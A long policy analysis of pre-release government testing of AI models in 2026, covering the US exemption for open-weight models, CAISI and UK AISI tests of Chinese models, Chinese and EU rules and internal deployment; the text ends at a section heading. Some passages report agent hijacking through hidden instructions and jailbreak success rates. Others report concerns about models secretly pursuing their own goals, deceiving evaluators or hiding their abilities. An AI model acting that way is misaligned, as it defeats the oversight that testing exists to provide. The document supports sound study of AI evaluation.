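### How the exemption arose

Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish between open and closed models. Two months later, on 4 August 2026, officials told AI developers that open-weight models would not go through the voluntary tests, according to two people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Reuters. The Business Times published the Reuters report as *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. Reuters gave Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models.

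The White House has not published a reason for the exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption, citing three unnamed people. According to the article, the administration wanted to prevent serious security risks but feared that heavy regulation would make the United States lose the technology race to Beijing. The article also noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. Either that fear or the gap in performance could explain the exemption, but the article does not quote an official giving one as the reason.

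Nvidia had an interest in the outcome because it publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that people use to run them. Axios reported that Nvidia staff took part in the White House meetings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models, had also visited the White House that week. None of these accounts says that Huang asked for the exemption, so the timing is weak evidence of his influence.

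### Has the White House widened the tests?

The exemption looked temporary almost immediately. On 5 August, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they might add open-weight models to the framework later. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

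No public evidence shows that this had happened by early December, when the framework was still unpublished. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, would have been a natural first case, but there is no public record of a government test. Officials could have changed the rules and told only the participating companies. On the public record, though, the exemption still stands and the change remains a reported plan.

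Much would depend on what "frontier-level" means. The framework reportedly covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a relative standard. An open-weight model that stays four months behind the best closed model would never meet it, however dangerous both became. The order's cyber threshold could work as an absolute standard. If Mythos Preview crossed that threshold in April, an open-weight model that later matched its cyber capabilities would cross it too, even if closed models had become more capable by then.

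In the autumn, US policymakers focused mostly on who uses Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* cited a November Reuters report that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose their use of these models. The two House committees urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Disclosure rules and bans could lead fewer companies to rely on a risky model, but attackers would ignore them.

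### The arguments for and against

#### Competition with China

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it will cede this part of the market to China. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies choose Chinese models for their price, near-frontier performance and freedom to customise, and that the US has no competitive alternative. An extra hurdle for American releases could weaken the US position further.

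A voluntary review of at most 30 days would be a modest hurdle, but not a trivial one in a market where Z.ai followed its June model with a stronger one by September. Some people who worry about competition also want testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get antitrust protection so they could cooperate on security. The institute thinks some models could be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, though it admits the range of such models is narrow.

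On the day officials announced the exemption, five Democratic senators warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look more attractive. But they also asked for a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent.

A better version of the competition argument is that while Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, testing a weaker American one does little for security, since an attacker can download the Chinese model instead. This argument no longer holds when an American company is about to publish a model stronger than any already available to download. Testing would be most useful in that case, which the reported August plan seems meant to cover.

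#### The burden on developers

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the whole framework as "de facto licensing" and expected it to be "arbitrary and burdensome". His complaint was not specific to open models, but small companies would feel such a burden most. A start-up with twenty employees may struggle to keep an unreleased model in a secure environment for a month and log everyone who uses it, while a large developer can find the staff. The start-up may also need the revenue or publicity from the launch.

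A framework that covered only state-of-the-art models would affect few start-ups, because training one costs far more than most small companies can afford. Small companies that modify someone else's open-weight model are harder to deal with. If every modified version counted as a new model, reviewers would have thousands to assess. The White House could avoid this by testing only the original release and trying to measure how much further training could add to its abilities.

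Exempting all open-weight models has the advantage of simplicity, because even a small developer that cannot see the framework knows that it does not apply to those models.

#### Openness as protection

Supporters of open models also argue that openness improves security. The French developer Mistral presents its trillion-parameter open-weight model, Le Chonk, as a cyber-defence tool for companies and governments. It stresses that nobody can switch the model off centrally, according to the-geek.ru's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*. This is a serious advantage for anyone outside the United States, because a foreign hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 for defence would have lost it overnight when Washington's June directive took effect.

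Rayan Krishnan, who runs the AI testing company Vals, argues that cheap open models also give defenders a strong incentive to move away from proprietary ones. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that open availability can make a model easier to evaluate, since researchers do not need the developer's permission.

But attackers get the same low price, and their access can't be switched off either. Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at the security company Sophos, said in response to Le Chonk that advanced models need monitoring and controls whichever country they come from. Outside researchers also normally get the weights when everyone else does, so their evaluations come too late to affect the release. A government could test the model beforehand without preventing this later research.

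#### Irreversibility and incentives

One argument against the exemption is that a mistaken release is permanent. PYMNTS emphasises that a powerful open model is difficult to recall and that users can remove its safeguards. Campus Technology argues that the exemption will become harder to defend as open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones. Both points suggest that open-weight models need at least as much testing before release as closed ones. The framework instead offers early testing only for closed models, which developers can still fix or withdraw after release.

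The exemption could also encourage developers to publish weights to avoid review. This incentive is weak at present because a company can decline a review, while publishing the weights would let competitors sell its best model. The incentive would grow if Congress made testing compulsory only for closed models, or if refusing a voluntary review became as risky as the Center for American Progress believes it already is. It would also be stronger for a company like Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and loses less by giving a model away.

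### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models match the abilities of closed models after a lag, which Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 at four months. In July, UK AISI estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

Epoch AI's figure describes general capability. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on its index, a four-month lag equals 4.7 points, which is more than any single step in the GPT-5 series. On a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, an open model 4.7 points behind would score about 27 per cent if the closed model scored 50 per cent.

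The four-month figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to any one pair of models. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.4's score is 3.8 points wide, equivalent to more than three months of progress. Epoch AI's general index also leaves out the cybersecurity benchmarks in its cyber index, so the four-month figure should not be treated as a measure of hacking ability, still less of ability to help with biological weapons.

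UK AISI's estimate is more useful for judging cyber risk, but it is based on two Chinese models at one point in time. American open-weight models may be further behind. Hedlin applies the estimate to "leading open-weight models" in general, which is fair if "leading" means the strongest available to an attacker. The estimate does not show that a typical open-weight model is only seven months behind.

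CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 provides a rough check on the estimates from UK AISI and Epoch AI. It found that the model trailed comparable closed models by about four months in cyber capability and about six months in general capability. The cyber lag is at the low end of UK AISI's range, while the general lag is longer than Epoch AI's average. Different benchmarks or ordinary variation between models could explain these differences. A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable summary of all three estimates, but they can't show whether open models are catching up faster in cyber than in other areas.

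In the most worrying example, an American frontier developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) could build complete cyber exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee's foreword does not name the developer, and an American company has a commercial interest in warning about a cheap Chinese rival. NIST found that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far, which makes the report more plausible but does not establish that the model equalled Mythos Preview.

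The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their own example shows a lag of five months, which is hardly different from six, but the abilities Chinese models gained after that lag had changed. A six-month lag is fairly comfortable when the best closed models can barely complete a simple attack, but much less so once they can take over a company network.

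Vals compared models more directly on two simulated corporate networks. In one, the model started from a public website, and in the other it had to break into one company to reach another. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, against 81 per cent for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, while one with GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46.

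A gap of eight percentage points can't be converted into a gap in months without knowing how earlier closed models did on the same tasks. Many of the tasks may also have been easy for both systems, which would make them look closer than they are. The price difference matters even if DeepSeek is clearly weaker, because an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol, and often needs only one of them to succeed.

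### When a tested ability becomes downloadable

The lag can be used to estimate roughly when a closed model's abilities will be available to anyone. The table adds four and seven months to the dates of four closed-model releases, including the joint release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Closed model | Release | Downloadable equivalent after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
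| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |

These dates are projected from past lags, and only the first row has a reported result to compare with the projection. If the report about Zhipu's model is right, the model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in September, within the projected range.

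Government testers get somewhat longer to prepare. If they receive a closed model a month before its release, they have about five to eight months between first seeing an ability and finding it in an open-weight model. Testing closed models therefore gives early warning about open ones too. Officials lose less knowledge through the exemption than it first appears, because they will usually have already seen the same level of ability in a closed model. They will not know which open-weight model will reach that level first, or exactly when.

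The same calculation limits what a company can achieve by restricting a closed model. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to a few partners, but this gave defenders only months to prepare. The protection lasted for partners who used that time to find and fix flaws, but not for anyone who relied on attackers lacking such a model.

Restrictions on access could lengthen the lag. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, Chinese developers will find it harder to copy a model that its owner shares with only a few partners. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and these estimates would not cover a model whose weights stay private. More competition would probably shorten the lag, and Mistral says that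 Le Chonk already equals or beats the leading Chinese models at automated programming and cybersecurity.

An attacker who downloads one of the largest models also needs specialised hardware to run it, which they would have to buy or rent. The cost may stop an amateur for a while, but at the prices Vals reported it will not stop a criminal group.

### What developers did instead

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tried to measure their worst-case risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the work. OpenAI's researchers took the role of a well-resourced attacker and trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag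 challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to release the model.

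This method suits open-weight models well because it measures what a model can still do after someone removes its safeguards. A government institute could also use it, given a few weeks and enough computing power. The method has two main weaknesses, besides OpenAI judging its own product.

The result covers only attacks that were possible in 2025. Later users can train the same weights with better methods, connect them to better software or let them work for longer, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if these changes push it past the limit. A careful tester would leave a margin for this, and a model that only just passed would be a poor candidate for release.

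The standard for comparing open-weight models can also rise gradually, much as small updates to a closed model add up. If each release may be slightly more capable than the strongest model already available for download, every developer can truthfully say that its own adds little. Comparing each release with a fixed level of danger too would prevent this. Under the comparative test alone, an American company could now justify publishing a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability by pointing out that Zhipu has already published one.

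Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, six days after officials announced the exemption. Hedlin uses it as an example of an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal device. Meta had no announced testing agreement and the framework did not apply, so Meta alone decided whether to publish the model. A model of that size is unlikely to match a flagship at hacking or biology, which makes the lack of a government test less troubling. But nobody can monitor how people use a model on their own laptops, so any dangerous ability it did have would be especially hard to contain.

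Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, raises the question on a larger scale. Meta lowered its "high risk" rating of the original, closed Muse Spark only after adding safeguards. These included monitoring for misuse, which Meta cannot do when the model runs on other people's machines. If the open version has similar knowledge of chemistry and biology, the rating before safeguards is the better guide to its risk.

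## Foreign developers

Government institutes usually test Chinese models after the public can already use them. No Chinese developer has an announced agreement with the American centre or UK AISI, so staff at these institutes download the weights or use a hosted version. France's Mistral was on the Bletchley list in 2023, but no government test of a Mistral model before release is publicly known.

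### American tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The table shows how long seven models had been available when CAISI published its findings.

| Model | Release | Public report | Days | Main comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
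| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 | The same four |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 | The same four |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss, the three DeepSeek models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
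| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | GLM-5.2, unnamed American models |

#### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. In figures CAISI published in December, GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent of the hacking challenges in Cybench and V3.1 solved 40.0 per cent.

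CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while it works, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. When a common jailbreak was used, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

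DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and one American model cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 for similar performance. These findings had little to do with dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the day before the report came out.

#### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

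CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The size of the improvement varied by benchmark. On the hacking tests, Kimi matched V3.1 at 40.0 per cent on Cybench but scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, where V3.1 scored 36.7. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems.

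CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined the results into a single score. Its method resembles that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but gives every task the same slope. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 749 for GPT-5.4 mini, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro would solve it half the time.

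| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%* | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

*CAISI estimated this score from a subset of the tasks.

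On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro performed roughly as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Part of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train models on its answers. CAISI had also committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them based on the results. But it had to estimate one score from a subset, the hacking score, which matters most to a security agency.

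#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when given ten exploit-writing tasks without an obviously malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking better than earlier Chinese models, and none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

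UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's software for running web code and scores how far it gets towards taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

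On The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to.

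### What these tests come too late for

A test after release can still help people choose a model. A company that plans to let an agent read its email needs to know how easily an attacker could hijack the agent. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, defended the DeepSeek reports in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that the reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He was responding to reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing.

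CAISI also cut its delay in warning defenders from 40 days for V3.1 to seven for V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). In that time, testers could run a short set of automated tests but not a long search for weaknesses.

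Even 72 hours is too late to stop anyone downloading the weights. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes' report came out up to four days before the weights did. Moonshot could have delayed publication in response to the findings, but neither institute could require it to, and the company published the weights anyway.

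This two-stage release gives the institutes their best chance to test a model from a Chinese developer that won't sign an agreement, because they can test the hosted version before anyone has a permanent copy. But they depend on the company's service to do so. NIST said the hosting setup limited the institutes to selected tests, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

The published American tests also cover biology poorly. The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro include general science questions, and the one on Kimi K3 covers only hacking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI measured whether the model would answer sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A model that gave long, wrong answers would therefore look more dangerous on that test than a model that gave short, correct answers. By contrast, Huxiu says the think tank's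 report cites a virology test on which DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 per cent, against a human average of 22.6 per cent.

By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading Chinese model, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware. No public American test of that model is known, and the centre had stopped publishing its research by then.

### Are the tests fair?

Critics objected to the 2025 DeepSeek report's politics as much as its methods. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department was promoting American AI while its own centre tested both American and Chinese models.

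Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their refusals removed, called CAISI's report on DeepSeek a "hit piece". His best argument is that it did not clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights on one's own machine, which does not. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford also points out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights, and that CAISI did not test American models for American bias.

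Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He complains that CAISI left out other open models, but it included OpenAI's gpt-oss. He also says CAISI gave no method for finding DeepSeek more expensive per token, but CAISI's claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance, and a model with cheap tokens can still cost more if it needs many of them. His objection to private benchmarks is partly justified because outsiders can't check them, but publishing the questions would let developers train models on them.

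The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized the V4 Pro report more specifically, noting that CAISI's chart showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening while an independent index showed it holding steady. The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, but CAISI also reported results that favored DeepSeek. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its earlier finding about DeepSeek's costs. CAISI's next assessment, of GLM-5.2, found a smaller lag than the one for V4 Pro, so a single model was weak evidence of a trend.

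The Kimi K3 comparison has a different problem. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the leading American models. They also switched off those models' filters, which is the right way to compare capability, but ordinary customers can't buy the unfiltered versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of the tests. For a criminal without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and an American model could therefore be much smaller than 32 against 76.

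### The Chinese state check

Chinese chatbots must undergo a state check before launch, but it mostly concerns what they say. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The company assesses its own service and submits the results with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. Officials can then test the service themselves.

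A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard based on it followed in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It samples at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

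The company also tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything remotely political.

The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to the possible use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, and to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangerous capabilities, so a model could pass the Chinese assessment and still be able to take over a company network.

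Chinese officials have become more concerned about such risks. A new version of China's AI safety governance framework, published on 14 September 2026, warns that models may gain access or resources without permission, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it under the internet regulator's supervision. The framework classifies risks and ways to deal with them, which is different from requiring a government test before release.

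#### Weights for download

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China, and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as offering a service. Developers like DeepSeek also run public chatbots in China, so most of their main models probably go through the filing process in some form. The filed service includes keyword filters and monitoring, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

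A company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights has to deal with the Chinese regulator itself if it builds the chatbot in China, but not if it builds it in Brazil, where it has no Chinese users to protect.

#### What Chinese companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety results for 31 (3.6 per cent) of the 857 releases by nine large Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Arab48. Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch day. The firm counted smaller sizes and variants as separate releases and did not apply a main model's results to them, which lowers the percentage. It also warned that models without published results may still have been tested.

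Z.ai signed the same Seoul commitments as Google, under the name Zhipu, but CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai later published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. Chinese law requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

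### Mistral and other developers

France has had an evaluation institute, INESIA, since early 2025. It coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. Mistral has no publicly known agreement to give its models to INESIA, UK AISI or the American centre before release. The French armed forces ministry has a contract to use Mistral's technology and may well test what it buys, but those tests need not happen before a model's public release.

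Mistral's open-weight model Le Chonk is harder to classify than a Chinese release. If it is as strong at cybersecurity as Mistral claims, a test by a friendly government would have been easy to arrange. France and Britain belong to an international network of AI testing institutes, whose members have run joint exercises. The network develops shared methods, but membership does not oblige a country's developers to submit anything for testing.

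Other developers outside China, such as Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver, also have no known agreement with the American or British institute for testing before release, though both companies signed the Seoul commitments. Neither usually competes for the highest scores on general benchmarks, so these gaps matter less for now than those among Chinese developers.

### The EU's powers

The European Union can legally require cooperation that the American and British institutes can only request. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Most developers based outside the EU also need a representative there.

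Open models are exempt from some of these duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The American framework, by contrast, reportedly exempts open models however capable they are.

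The computing threshold may still miss efficient models. A common estimate multiplies the parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek V3's training compute was about a third of the EU threshold. V3.1, the best DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 tests, was a further-trained version of V3 and probably stayed below the threshold too. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, but officials have to notice the model and justify designating it.

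Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if it suspects systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

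Developers do the required evaluations themselves, and none of these rules requires a government test before every release. Those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Mistral, also agreed to send the Commission a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they put it on the market. No Chinese company was among the signatories that the Commission announced in August 2025. Chinese developers have the same legal duties but have not promised to meet them by following the code.

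As of early December 2026, the Commission is not publicly known to have used its new powers to restrict a model or fine a developer. It may have requested documents or access privately, so it is unclear whether it has evaluated any models. The powers were only four months old, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek R1 qualifies for this extension, but V3.1 was released 19 days too late to qualify, unless the Commission treats it as an update to V3.

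### Can anyone bind a foreign developer?

Voluntary testing does not bind foreign developers, which is a fair criticism of the American system. It does not bind American companies either, but the US government has more ways to pressure them, such as the export controls it used on Fable 5. Those controls can't keep a Chinese model out of the United States.

Washington could use market access to put some pressure on foreign developers. The Commerce Department can already ban technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control, and in 2024 it used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In theory, it could require a government test before American businesses could use a Chinese model. This would give a developer that wanted to sell them its hosted service a reason to cooperate.

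The pressure would be weaker on a developer that gives its weights away, because it has less revenue to lose. Much of the burden would fall on American companies that had built products on the model, as Anysphere did with Cursor. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights. The EU's powers have the same limit, so it can keep a model out of a bank's customer service system far more easily than off a hacker's computer.

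Procurement reaches fewer users but is easier to arrange. According to NIST, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI systems for its USAi platform. Agencies could refuse to buy any model that had not passed an evaluation. This would suit Mistral or Cohere, which might want federal customers and have no obvious reason to fear an American test. It would have little influence on DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have almost no chance of winning federal contracts.

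**A US-China agreement** is the only one of these options that could lead to Chinese models being tested for dangerous capabilities before anyone can download them. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that China's own record of the meeting was short and added little detail. No testing arrangement has been made public since.

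The United States and China could each test their own developers' models and share a limited set of results, such as whether a model could complete a simulated network attack without help. This is more realistic than sharing the models themselves, since neither government is likely to give its best unreleased models to the other's security agencies. China could use its filing system to make its developers take part, while the United States currently cannot compel its own developers. But the filing system has no published test for hacking or biological weapons, so Chinese officials would first have to add one.

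## Models used only inside the company

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If one of the government institutes had existed then and had tested GPT-4 in the last month before launch, the findings might have come in time to protect customers, but OpenAI's staff would already have been using the model for five months. If a company never releases a model, there is no launch date to schedule a test around.

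### The argument about internal deployment

The GPT-4 example comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer by Apollo Research, which later tested Meta's Muse Spark. The primer predicts that companies will keep more of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly for as long as the systems are in use.

Developers keep some models internal mainly for commercial reasons. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive employees, so a model that can do some of their work may be more valuable for speeding up the development of its successor than for answering customers' questions. Keeping the model private also stops rivals from studying it.

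In April 2025 there was little evidence for this trend. OpenAI had kept Voice Engine, a speech model, in-house for more than a year. An Anthropic employee had said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. But companies can also delay a release out of caution, as OpenAI seems to have done with Voice Engine. The start-up Safe Superintelligence was a clearer case. It had announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, so any weaker model it built along the way would presumably stay in-house.

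Internal models can also work under looser conditions than public ones. Researchers at AI developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model that helps with AI research may be able to read the company's private code, change it and start training runs. To measure the risk from such a model, a government tester would need to know both what it can do and what it can access inside the company.

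Stix and colleagues worried most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while its developer uses it to build the next one. They also feared that a company could automate its research and pull far ahead of everyone else without the public or the government noticing. They acknowledged that their account of conditions inside companies was speculative, because companies had published almost nothing about them. They recommended, among other things, that developers write a system card before using a model internally and share it with the relevant government agencies.

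Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models may change faster than public ones. Developers have reason to update public models in steps because customers want a stable version. Staff can retrain an internal model continuously and connect it to other systems, so a test result may be out of date within weeks. Unlike the GPT-5 updates, which had names and release dates, these changes may have no new version number to prompt another test.

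Governments also have trouble asking for a model they don't know exists. Outsiders can learn about a public model from user complaints, press coverage and outside research, but for an internal model they have only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where regulators see a trial's protocol before it starts.

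The main counterargument is that internal use is the best way to discover a model's faults. The users are employees, the company can watch them, and it can switch the model off within minutes. A public launch exposes far more people to a fault and makes it harder to undo. This argument can be partly checked against three disclosures from July 2026.

### The model OpenAI paused

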